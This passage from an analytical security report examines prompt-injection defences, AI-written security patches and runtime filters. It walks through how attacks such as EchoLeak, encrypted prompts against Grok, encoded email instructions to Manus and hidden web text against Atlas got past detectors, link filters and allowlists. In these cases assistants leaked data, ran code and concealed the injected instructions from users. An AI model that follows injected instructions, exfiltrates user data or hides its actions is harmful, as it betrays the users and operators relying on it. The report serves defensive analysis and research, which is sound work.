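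All the attacks that got past the task-specific rules aimed to put a false statement in a report that the agent was allowed to write. Code quality also mattered. Of 33 ways to disguise a forbidden call, such as adding a second recipient, simple checks let through 18, careful checks 6 and task-specific rules 1.

Human approval appeared only in the simulations. The simulated reviewer was assumed to catch 90% of bad requests at first, falling to about 44% after ten earlier requests, before accounting for general fatigue. With no fixed rules behind the reviewer, an attacker who controlled the model always obtained a severe action eventually. Automatic refusal after one approval request cut the attacker's success rate to 17.3%. These numbers depend on assumptions about the reviewer, but a limit on repeated requests is sensible anyway.

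### A proven boundary

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, July 2026) ranks sources by trust, from the operator's instructions down to web pages. Data derived from several sources takes the lowest rank among them, and only sufficiently trusted sources can authorise an action. A program checked 8,729 combinations of inputs and found none in which untrusted text changed the chosen operation or authorised an action. A short mathematical argument extends the result to longer chains of inputs. Together, these results prove a more limited claim than immunity to prompt injection.

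The proof assumes that the operator labels each source correctly and that nobody has compromised the monitor or the code that carries out actions. Untrusted text can still supply data for an authorised action, so the shop would need its own rule about whose orders the assistant may fetch, even if the email could not change the assistant's task.

Shkolnikov tested the safety of the answer text but did not prove it. An unmodified Gemma model resisted 27% of injected instructions. It resisted 94% after a preliminary step rewrote untrusted text to remove commands and the system marked each source's rank. An adaptive attacker lowered this to 87%, but with only 30 scenarios, the true rate could be between about 70% and 95%. In one failure, the model wrote a haiku instead of a summary. That was harmless, but the same weakness could produce a false promise to a customer.

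### What the rules miss

Wrong labels undermine every system that relies on them. If an employee pastes a malicious email into a chat window, the system treats it as a trusted request. Narisetty and colleagues warn that FIDES, another label-based system, treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) tracks the probability that data is sensitive, because a model that assigns labels will sometimes be wrong.

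Results with labels also vary. In *A2M* (2026), an optimised attack still succeeded 11% to 23% of the time against label-based rules modelled on FIDES, depending on the attack's goal. *SafeFlow* (2026) relies partly on a model to reconstruct how data moved, and attacks that tried to hide those movements succeeded 21% to 25% of the time.

Side channels reveal information without sending it openly. The CaMeL paper demonstrates one in which an attacker triggers an error that depends on private data. The attacker learns something about the data from whether the program continues, even though the system never sends a forbidden message.

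Rules on actions also don't stop harmful text, such as a false promise of a refund. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) points out that separate actions can also add up to harm. If the shop allows automatic refunds of up to $20, an attacker could request a hundred of them unless the rule also limits the total.

Sending difficult cases to a person creates work. In the simulations by Aljumaily and colleagues, one of the safest designs needed 0.57 approvals per ordinary task. At that rate, a shop with 1,000 emails a day would have 570 requests to review, and probably more, because only 40% of ordinary tasks in the simulation involved untrusted text. Busy staff might start approving requests without reading them.

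### What a platform would need to know

A closed-loop platform could write some of these rules itself, but only with detailed knowledge of the application. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) observes that enforcement depends on the information available when the check takes place. For the shop, this would include:

| What the platform needs to know | Where it could find out |
|---|---|
| Every way the assistant can read data or act | Code and API scans |
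| What each tool accepts and returns | API documentation |
| Who is making the request | Login and mail systems |
| Who owns each record and who else may see it | Database and staff |
| Which sources and data fields to trust or protect | Staff, with automatic suggestions |
| Which actions each task needs, and their limits | Staff and past activity |

When discovery proves that the API returns any customer's orders, the platform can propose a rule that compares the order's owner with the sender. Rules that list what is allowed are also safer when the diagnosis misses something. If nobody thought of tracking numbers, the monitor blocks a lookup by tracking number, so the enquiry fails but no data leaks.

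That advantage disappears if some requests bypass the monitor. Shi and colleagues warn that Progent cannot protect an agent's built-in tools when it runs as a separate proxy. A design like CaMeL also plans before it sees any results, so the platform has to know tool formats in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that the standard tool descriptions left out what the tools return, so researchers had to add it. Adding this information is a modest, one-time job for a stable set of tools, but CaMeL's policies are harder to transfer. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one comparison because those policies were specific to another benchmark.

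Scans cannot determine what the shop intends. For example, the code may not show whether someone who receives a gift can see the order, or how large a refund the assistant may give. Past activity can suggest an answer, but it may include mistakes and leave out rare legitimate requests. A platform could draft the rules and test them on recorded traffic, but someone who knows the business would still have to approve them and review them whenever the assistant gets a new tool.

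## Automatic fixing in production

Google, GitHub and other companies use language models to write security fixes for real software. In nearly all the systems with published results, a person approves each fix before it goes live. The results are therefore better evidence of how good the fixes are than of how safe it would be to deploy them without review.

### The LiteLLM patch

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that companies place between their applications and the language models they use. It stores the keys to those models, which makes it attractive to attackers. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) describes a flaw in a feature that tests the connection to a new tool server. (A CVE number identifies a publicly catalogued vulnerability.) The test accepted a complete configuration, including a command for LiteLLM to run on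 its own machine. LiteLLM ran the command for anyone with a valid key, even one with few privileges, so an ordinary user could take over the machine. As in the shop's orders API, LiteLLM didn't check what the caller was allowed to do.

The flaw became public in April 2026. In *Security Update*, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), who run LiteLLM, describe its fix, which lets only administrators use the connection test. The fix also limits the command to seven programs, including Python, Node and Docker, and checks the program's name when the request arrives and again just before running it. Dholakia and Jaffer use a different CVE number but describe the same test feature and the same first stable release with a fix.

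Researchers at TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, found that they could still exploit the flaw after the update. According to etn.se, a Swedish electronics news site, the version history showed that someone had used AI to write the patch, and the researchers got around it in less than a second. That is presumably how long the finished attack took to run, not how long the researchers took to devise it.

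The Swedish report doesn't explain the bypass, but LiteLLM's description of the fix suggests one likely weakness. The fix checks only the program's name against a list of permitted programs. This offers little protection if the list includes a program such as Python, which can run whatever code the caller passes to it.

TrendAI blames language models' tendency to choose a common, well-documented remedy for each type of flaw, which may stop one attack without fixing the cause. This explanation is consistent with the fixes in the earlier experiments that addressed only symptoms. However, one patch can't establish a general tendency, and TrendAI's parent company sells security products.

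TrendAI also examined 4,459 publicly accessible LiteLLM installations. About 2,900 of them (65%) ran a version older than the patch. The other 1,560 or so had the patch but were still not fully protected. Their risk depended on whether the bypass requires an administrator's account, which etn.se doesn't specify.

Attackers targeted the original flaw. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 June and gave federal agencies two weeks to deal with it. TrendAI saw attackers try to use it to steal cloud credentials from honeypots, which are decoy systems that record attacks. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports attacks on the same test feature in another company's honeypots. The attempts continued into the autumn, and GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, lists 167 connections to honeypots on 7 November. None of these reports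 shows that attackers used TrendAI's bypass, which they had little need for while so many installations were unpatched.

It is unclear whether a person approved the patch. CodSpeed's *fix(mcp): block arbitrary command execution via stdio transport* shows part of the history of what is probably the same pull request. One developer's account submitted the listed changes, including one in response to comments from Greptile, an AI code reviewer. The pull request was later merged, but the history doesn't show who approved it. The case is an example of a bad machine-written fix, but it isn't evidence of what difference human review would have made.

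### Why more fixes are failing

One bad patch is weak evidence of how often fixes fail. Terra Security, a security company, looked for failed fixes in every published CVE record and every GitHub-reviewed advisory. The company counted a fix as failed if a later advisory described it as incomplete or possible to bypass, according to Help Net Security's *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (2026).

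The share of open-source fixes reported broken within 90 days rose from below 0.5% to 2.3% after March 2026, according to ITPro's *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability ‘maps’* (2026). Terra puts the rise at roughly eightfold, which implies a starting rate of about 0.3%. The CVE records also show a jump that year.

Terra doesn't attribute the rise directly to AI. One possible explanation is that fixes have become worse, either because models write more of them or because maintainers are rushing to keep up with reports. The timing partly fits, since the rise began in the spring, as AI companies were announcing new security models. But the published figures don't separate machine-written fixes from human ones.

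Another possibility is that more people and models are examining each fix. A published patch shows attackers and researchers where to look because they can see which lines changed. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) reports a warning from Unit 42, a research group at Palo Alto Networks, that working backwards from a patch takes much less effort than finding the flaw from scratch. Terra's data somewhat support this explanation. Fixes for flaws on CISA's exploited list are later reported broken about four times as often as other fixes from the same vendors, probably because more researchers study them.

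Private vulnerability reports on GitHub also rose, from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 a week by May, according to *The Same Bug Was True and False in the Same Week*, a newsletter from Pixee, which sells code-fixing tools. Most of these reports probably concerned new flaws, but the people and tools that produced them could also look for weaknesses in old fixes.

Older data show many incomplete fixes. A University of Texas at Dallas study, covered in Help Net Security's *Multi-patch vulnerability fixes can leave open source exposed* (2026), examined 1,646 open-source vulnerabilities from 1999 to 2025 that had more than one patch, and 641 of them involved an incomplete fix. The 1,646 were about one in fifteen of all open-source vulnerabilities with a linked patch, so roughly 2.6% of the larger group had an incomplete fix. This is close to the rate Terra now reports, although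 the Texas study had no 90-day limit. In one 2012 case, a new safety check in Linux mixed up two types of number, and attackers could still get past it until a second patch arrived 18 days later.

Terra would miss the many broken fixes that never appear in an advisory. Netlas' *When Patches Fail* cites a study of 8,100 security patches in which 15.5% needed further fixes. About 85% of the unreliable patches had no public notice that they were incomplete. PentesterLab (2026), which teaches people to find security flaws, gives one reason. Its author regularly finds and reports ways around published patches but rarely gets a separate CVE entry for them. If researchers publicly reported 16% of broken fixes instead of 2%, Terra's figure would rise eightfold even if the fixes were no worse.

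The mix of flaws may also have changed. Terra found that fixes fail unusually often for flaws whose standard remedy is a list of forbidden inputs, such as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to places the attacker can't reach directly. AI tools find many flaws of this kind. Only 8% of the 14,090 vulnerabilities that Unit 42's system reported were of types that fuzzing usually finds. But a change in the mix is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Even if fixes for such flaws failed ten times as often as others, and their share of all fixes grew from 10% to 40%, the overall failure rate would rise to only about 2.4 times its earlier level.

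Greater scrutiny seems the most likely main cause, because it fits both the surge in reports and the number of bad fixes in earlier years. But the fixes may also have become worse. Researchers could test this by having the same tools attack samples of fixes from 2024 and 2026. If the tools broke similar shares of both, quality probably hasn't fallen much.

Even if the fixes are no worse, the extra scrutiny makes a bad one more dangerous. In February 2026, Microsoft patched a Windows flaw that a hacking group was already exploiting. The security company Akamai found a way around the patch, and Microsoft released another in April. CISA later added the second flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities too. The developers of Roundcube, a webmail program, blocked links to private network addresses in March but missed other ways of writing the same addresses. They had to publish fixes for three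 more vulnerabilities between May and August. Neither case is known to involve an AI-written fix.

These examples matter most for platforms that patch open-source components, because attackers can read those patches. The shop's fix to its own API is private, so an outsider could still probe the live API but couldn't compare the old code with the new.

Scanning the code again may not reveal an incomplete fix. The Texas researchers asked seven detection models to label patched code as vulnerable or clean, and every model was right less than half the time. The models often gave a function the same label before the first patch, after it and after the final one, because each patch changed so little code. The team tested open research models, several of them fairly old, and left out commercial scanners because those might already contain signatures for the public vulnerabilities in the test. But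 co-author Weiliang Qi expects commercial scanners to have similar difficulty with unfamiliar incomplete fixes.

### What repair systems have achieved

The companies that build repair systems report better results:

| System | Reported result | Who decides what goes in |
|---|---|---|
| Google's CodeMender | 72 fixes contributed to open-source projects, April to October 2025 | Project maintainers |
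| Google's AI tools for Chrome | 1,072 security bugs fixed in two releases | Google's engineers |
| Patch the Planet | 64 pull requests to 19 projects in its first week | Project maintainers |
| GitHub's earlier Autofix | Four times the human-only fix rate for old alerts | GitHub's customers |

Google's figure for CodeMender, which Help Net Security repeats, includes fixes to projects with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. This suggests that an agent can produce useful repairs in large codebases, at least for the flaws Google selected. The count doesn't show how many other fixes maintainers rejected.

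Google has since offered a preview of CodeMender to customers. According to Help Net Security's *Google gives developers an AI bug hunter that also writes patches* (2026), the agent first runs an attack in a sandbox to prove that a flaw is exploitable. It then writes a patch, and a model checks whether the patch breaks anything else. Every change to the customer's code needs manual approval, even though Google presents the product as a step towards self-healing software.

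The Chrome result is larger in scale. According to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026), versions 149 and 150 fixed more security bugs than the previous 23 stable releases combined. AI tools draft patches, review them and write tests before Google's engineers review the changes. The published total doesn't separate AI-written patches from human ones, so we can't tell from it what the tools could do without an expert security team like Chrome's, which few companies have.

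OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits launched Patch the Planet on 22 June 2026. Tech Trenches reports 64 pull requests from the project but not how many the maintainers accepted. Trail of Bits engineers checked every finding before it reached a maintainer, so both the engineers and the maintainers reviewed the work.

GitHub's claim comes from Marcelo Oliveira's interview with Help Net Security. It implies that if a team without Autofix cleared 100 old alerts in a given period, a similar team with Autofix would clear 400. But the teams might not be similar, because those that turn it on may already care more about clearing their backlog. The figure also doesn't show how well the newer agent would work unsupervised, because the earlier version of Autofix only suggested fixes. In the same interview, Oliveira recommends judging a codebase by whether its high-risk exposure falls over time,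 which the fourfold figure doesn't measure.

Google, OpenAI and GitHub all sell AI tools and benefit from good results. None of the four figures comes with a count of fixes that were rejected, reverted or later bypassed. The most useful record for a buyer would track every proposed fix for several months, including the failures.

Trail of Bits has also challenged 1Password's bleak results, according to *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026), an Open Source Security Foundation guide. Trail of Bits objected that some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix or prohibited testing, and that the models used only their default reasoning settings. It found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit.

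That is much more encouraging than 1Password's 26%, but Trail of Bits counted patches that stopped one known attack, while 1Password required a patch to remove the flaw and keep the program's behaviour. The figures also cover different sets of patches. They are still a good warning about validation gates, because a gate that did little more than replay the exploit would have accepted most of these patches. The guide tells developers not to assume AI can correctly fix every vulnerability.

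Some problems appear only after a change reaches users. In a survey of 200 engineering leaders cited by Tech Trenches, 43% of AI-generated code changes needed manual debugging in production after passing earlier checks. Lightrun, which ran the survey, sells debugging tools. The figure covers all kinds of code changes and relies on the leaders' own reports, so it isn't a failure rate for security fixes. But it suggests that many companies' existing tests would not reliably stop faulty fixes from reaching production.

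The production record is too thin to show whether unattended fixing is safe. None of these accounts describes a security fix that went live without human approval and then failed, but none describes a large deployment of such fixes either. Data Theorem offers unattended fixing, but its launch documents contain no results from customers. A company that deployed a bad fix to its own private code would also have little reason to publish the details.

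### The access that a repair agent needs

In the SWExploit experiment, misleading bug reports led repair agents to write vulnerable patches. If an agent can also use the company's credentials, a prompt injection could make it reveal them. Attackers already send injections without knowing what will read them. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists these "blind" attempts among the activity in Wiz's honeypots.

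Two attacks in 2026 show how valuable such access is, although neither is known to have involved prompt injection against a repair agent. The first exploited Trivy, an open-source vulnerability scanner that runs in the build pipelines of thousands of software projects. A scanner needs broad read access, including to settings and memory that may contain passwords and keys. Trend Micro explains that a compromised scanner can therefore use its legitimate permissions to collect secrets.

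The campaign that compromised Trivy also reached LiteLLM in March, and the attackers published malicious versions of it. The security company Hudson Rock later linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Trivy only needed to read code and settings. A repair agent in the same pipeline would also need to write code, so an attacker who controlled it might be able to change the code without first stealing a password.

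The second attack happened on 21 October. LiteLLM believes that the attacker got into one of its internal systems, which was open to the internet, and took GitHub access tokens from the logs. It suspects that the attacker entered through a recently patched vulnerability but hasn't confirmed this. The company has observed the coding agent Claude Code including a user's token in text that LiteLLM may then log.

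The tokens gave far more access than an agent needs to propose a fix, and with them the attacker controlled three engineers' accounts. The attacker used one account to change the release process and start a release, another to approve it, and the third to delete records. The resulting version of LiteLLM stole credentials from anyone who installed it. It stayed on PyPI, the main repository for Python packages, for an hour and 44 minutes, and some copies were available elsewhere for longer.

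LiteLLM's release process required approval from a second account, but the attacker controlled both accounts. A closed-loop platform could have the same problem if its agent used an engineer's token. The agent should have its own account, which can propose a change but can't approve it, edit the tests or alter the release process. A company can also split the work between two programs. One would read the bug report and write a patch without access to credentials, and the other would run the validation gate and submit the patch without reading the report. A malicious report could still lead to a bad patch, but an attacker would find it much harder to use the report to steal a key or publish a release.

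The October attack also complicates the case for installing fixes automatically. A company that automatically installed the newest LiteLLM release during those hours would have installed the malware, which it could have avoided by waiting until the next day. But installing updates slowly is also dangerous, as the 2,900 unpatched LiteLLM systems show. Tuskira, a security company, estimates in Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) that three to five months pass between when an open-source flaw is privately reported and when a fix reaches a company's systems. Testing alone often takes two to six weeks, partly because a fix can change a program's timing or make it reject inputs that used to work. Automatic updates would shorten this delay.

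Delaying all updates by a day or two would reduce this risk but leave known flaws open for longer. Exempting releases marked as urgent security fixes wouldn't solve the problem, because an attacker who controls the release process can mark a malicious version as urgent. Waiting is safer when a company can block the vulnerable feature in the meantime, as LiteLLM users could with the connection test. Such a block also doesn't depend on the patch being correct.

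## Runtime blocking in production

Researchers have used prompt injections to bypass the safeguards of several widely used AI products, and the vendors have usually blocked the specific method used. Few victims are publicly known so far. It is impossible to tell from this how often blocking works, because nobody can count the attacks that go unnoticed.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data through it with a single email, an attack they called EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's disclosure. An employee only had to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the attacker's email along with confidential material, and didn't have to click on anything.

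The attack got past three safeguards:

| Safeguard | Purpose | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Block emails that contain injections | The instructions read like an ordinary business request to the employee |
| Link filter | Remove outside links from Copilot's answers | The link was in a format that the filter didn't recognise |
| List of approved addresses | Stop the chat window from loading images from unknown sites | The request went to a Microsoft Teams service on the list, which passed it on |

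The stolen data was part of the image's address, so it reached the attacker as soon as the chat window tried to display the image. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have noticed at most a broken image.

The same kind of disguise got attacks past this detector and the detectors in the 2025 experiment. The failure of the address list is more worrying, because the list is a fixed rule outside the model. It blocked direct requests to the attacker's server, but one approved service would fetch content from anywhere, so the list could not stop this attack.

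Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, had the same weakness. Its list of allowed image sources included a Google address that also hosts Google Forms, which can store data sent in a request (Willison, 2026, *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*). A malicious email could therefore make the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's form. PromptArmor, the security company that found the flaw, said Superhuman fixed it quickly.

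Microsoft deployed its fix for EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure, and said it had no evidence that attackers had used the flaw. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips unusual links and embedded images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some situations, which is safer but makes Copilot less useful.

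### Encrypted and encoded instructions

Other researchers have hidden the instructions from the filter by encrypting them. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes a test in which Rony Utevsky of the security company Adversa put encrypted instructions and their key on a web page. When a user asked xAI's Grok to summarise the page, Grok decrypted the instructions, followed them, and sent the user's personal data to an outside address. The guardrails had scanned the page only as fixed text, so they did not check the decrypted instructions.

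Adversa's researchers told xAI about the problem in June, and Grok was still leaking data when the story appeared in August. The same method got past safety rules in Google's Gemini. SC Media also mentions an attack from the same week that used a hidden input to make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a password, more than a year after the EchoLeak fix.

The Grok attack resembles the case in the earlier proof about encrypted instructions, but it was much easier to prevent because the key was on the page. A filter could also have decrypted the text, or checked it again after Grok decrypted it. A rule that stopped Grok from sending personal data to unknown addresses would have worked without decrypting anything.

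The AI agent Manus caught one prompt injection too late to block it. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports a test in which security researchers at Salt Labs connected Manus to a Gmail account and sent it emails with hidden instructions. Manus started to follow a plainly worded one, but a safeguard flagged the action as dangerous and interrupted it. The researchers then tried several ways of encoding the instructions, and one worked. Manus ran the code while apparently trying only to decode it, and warned the user afterwards.

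The test code was a harmless statement, so Salt Labs showed that an email could run code on the agent's server, but not that it could steal anything. The team reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the technique no longer works. It concludes that guardrails are "necessary but not sufficient" and that companies also need to control what an agent does with its tools.

Controlling one action is not always enough either. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes tests of OpenAI's Atlas browser that the security company Zenity presented at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. In one test, hidden text on a web page made the agent message every contact in the user's WhatsApp account. The researchers said Atlas's filters caught only threats written in English.

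In another test, Zenity's researchers got Atlas to put a tablet in an Amazon shopping cart, but OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from completing the purchase. The researchers then had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant to complete it, and the assistant did. A check at the payment itself would have covered both routes. Zenity reported its findings in January, and OpenAI says it has since strengthened Atlas's protections.

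### What attackers type

Researchers ran all these tests. Some of the evidence about criminals comes from the logs that AI coding tools leave on users' machines. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 study, draws on a large collection of these logs from attackers' machines.

Many of the attackers told the model that they owned the target system or had permission to test it, and the model usually complied. Others said they were taking part in a hacking competition, or split a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces. None of them used sophisticated encoding. Some models refused, but often too late. One man was building a tool to flood websites with traffic, apparently from nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions, and the model started to object only after it had written the basic tool. Another attacker switched to an uncensored model, which did the work without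 objecting.

These attackers typed their instructions directly into the models, and the safeguards that failed belonged to the models' suppliers. None of them injected text into another company's assistant, so the logs provide no evidence about how well a filter protects the shop. The logs do suggest that attackers use the simplest method that works. The sample may make attackers look less skilled than they are, because Cisco's researchers found logs only where someone had carelessly left them.

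The logs are more relevant to the closed-loop platform's other function, protecting conventional software. One French-speaking attacker used AI to turn public information about React2Shell, a serious flaw in a popular web framework, into an automated tool for stealing passwords and keys. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attacker scanned 9,180 hosts and took credentials and source code from 54 systems. Cisco's researchers rate this attacker as a novice-to-intermediate programmer. Companies may therefore have little time to block a newly published flaw before even modestly skilled attackers exploit it.

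### Injections on the public web

The best evidence on indirect injection comes from searches of the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) searched 1.2 billion URLs from a public archive for 3,963 typical phrases, then checked the matches by hand. This confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. Two other sources brought the total to 15,387 injections. The table shows their apparent aims, and its rows overlap because some injections had more than one.

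| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 |
| Keep AI systems from using content or personal data | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Website owners use many of these injections to try to keep AI systems away. Most are crude, and 54 templates account for 95% of them. About two-thirds of the pages with an available older copy already contained an injection a year earlier. Most injections on the web are therefore static attacks. The few that aim to steal data mainly target customer-support assistants like the shop's, which may have access to customer records.

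The team tested whether the injections work by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of them. Each page came in four formats, making 5,200 trials. The models followed the injection in 81 trials (1.6%), but the rate was 8% for small models given only the page's plain text. Removing the formatting makes a page shorter and cheaper to process, but it also removes signs that the injection was hidden from human readers. In six trials, the model flagged the injection but still followed it, so a warning in an assistant's reply doesn't prove that the attack failed.

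Google reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 after its own search of the same archive. It found pranks, search-engine manipulation and a few attempts at theft or destruction, but no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't publish the number of injections, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

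Both searches looked for known phrases, so they were more likely to find crude attacks. They would miss an injection that was encrypted or written like an ordinary business email. Khodayari and colleagues point out that Palo Alto Networks has reported disguised injections in its own data. A malicious site can also show an injection only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else. The archive also contains no private emails, which were the route into Copilot, Superhuman and Manus. The searches therefore suggest that a detector on an assistant that reads the open web will mostly encounter simple attacks, but they are much weaker evidence about an attacker who chooses a particular company and writes to it.

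### Why the record is lopsided

Published tests exaggerate how easily attacks succeed, because researchers who fail to get past a product usually have nothing to publish. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four teams that broke AI agents in ten days in July, but the number that tried and failed is unknown. Salt Labs says it tried several encodings before one worked. A single bypass proves that someone can beat a safeguard, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

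The number of known victims, by contrast, is biased low. Darktrace's *How email-delivered prompt injection attacks can target enterprise AI* (2026) puts confirmed victims at a handful as of May. Darktrace sells email security and would benefit from a larger number, so the figure is believable as a count of known cases. But a victim of an attack like EchoLeak would probably never notice, and a company that did notice might not announce it.

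Vendors' counts of blocked attacks don't show what share of attacks a filter stops, because the total number of attacks is unknown. Suppose a vendor reports a million blocks. If attackers made 1.01 million attempts, the filter stopped 99% of them, but if they made two million, it stopped half. The count also includes harmless messages that the filter blocked by mistake, so a vendor could raise the count by making the filter stricter. And if one attacker sends 20 versions of the same email, the vendor may count 20 attacks.

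*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) is a rare published report of a successful defense, and it includes the total number of attempts. Irarrázaval invited strangers to email his assistant and try to make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secret never leaked. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a few lines of security instructions. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, zero successes in 6,000 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.05% per email.

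The test was easier for the assistant than that figure suggests. Irarrázaval had told it not to reply, to save money, so the attackers got almost no feedback and could hardly adapt. At first it also read emails in batches, and the obvious attacks made it more likely to treat the rest as suspicious. Around the 500th email, it noted that it was probably part of a security exercise. The same model did far worse in the earlier test through a graphical interface, but the two results are compatible because attackers learn much less from an assistant that doesn't reply.

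### False alarms and delay

The web searches also show how many false alarms a simple filter can produce. The phrases that Khodayari and colleagues used matched 20,350 pages in the archive, and 9,676 of these contained a real injection. The false positive rate was only about one in 110,000 harmless pages, but injections are so rare that more than half of the flagged pages were harmless. Google had the same problem, as most of its initial matches were educational material about prompt injection.

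Even a correct match may not justify a block. The shop's assistant might look up a product on the manufacturer's website and retrieve a page that includes a hidden request not to train AI on its text. Discarding the page would prevent no harm, and the assistant would lose the information the customer wanted.

The delay a check adds depends on where it runs. An input filter has to finish before the model starts, and an output filter that needs the whole reply stops the assistant from showing it word by word. If a reply takes eight seconds to write, a customer in a chat window might see the first words after one second without the output filter, but would wait at least eight seconds with it. A customer waiting for an email would hardly notice the delay. Running the check alongside the assistant avoids the wait, but the assistant may then act before the check finishes.

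### When the blocking layer fails

If a filter that handles all of a company's traffic fails, it can stop all of that traffic. On 5 December 2025, an outage of about 25 minutes affected customers responsible for about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare carries (Cloudflare, 2025). The company had been trying to protect customers from React2Shell, the flaw that the French-speaking attacker exploited.

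Cloudflare's firewall holds part of each request in memory while it looks for attacks. To catch more attempts to exploit the flaw, Cloudflare began gradually raising the limit from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. That change caused no outage, but an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers switched the tool off through a system that updates every server within seconds. Switching it off triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years in an older version of Cloudflare's software, and the affected websites returned only error messages.

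The change reached the whole network within a minute. Automatic alerts came two minutes later, and the engineers reversed the change 21 minutes after that. If they had sent it to 1% of servers first and stopped at the alert, it would have disrupted about 0.3% of traffic instead of 28%. The outage affected only customers who used Cloudflare's managed firewall rules.

A longer outage on 18 November had a similar cause. Cloudflare had again sent a change to its whole network at once, intending to reduce a security risk. The outage lasted about two hours and ten minutes, according to the company's follow-up plan (Cloudflare, 2025).

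Blocking new flaws quickly still makes sense despite these outages. For many websites, 25 minutes of errors would do less harm than stolen passwords and source code. But a closed-loop platform that writes its own firewall rules and deploys them everywhere in minutes could cause the same kind of failure, perhaps without an engineer watching. It should release even urgent rules in stages, as it should with patches.

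A company also has to decide what happens when the filter breaks. A filter that fails closed stops all traffic, and one that fails open lets everything through unchecked. Cloudflare is moving towards failing open, and says some services will probably let customers choose. Failing open keeps websites running, but it gives attackers a reason to break the filter.

Very long inputs are one way to do that. In tests by Khodayari and colleagues, models failed to produce a usable summary in 25.8% of trials with complete, unprocessed web responses, because the text was too long for some of them. A detector built on a language model could fail for the same reason. If the shop's detector crashes, the assistant could reasonably keep answering general questions about delivery times. The rule that checks who owns an order should fail closed, because a delayed answer harms a customer less than having their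 address sent to a stranger.
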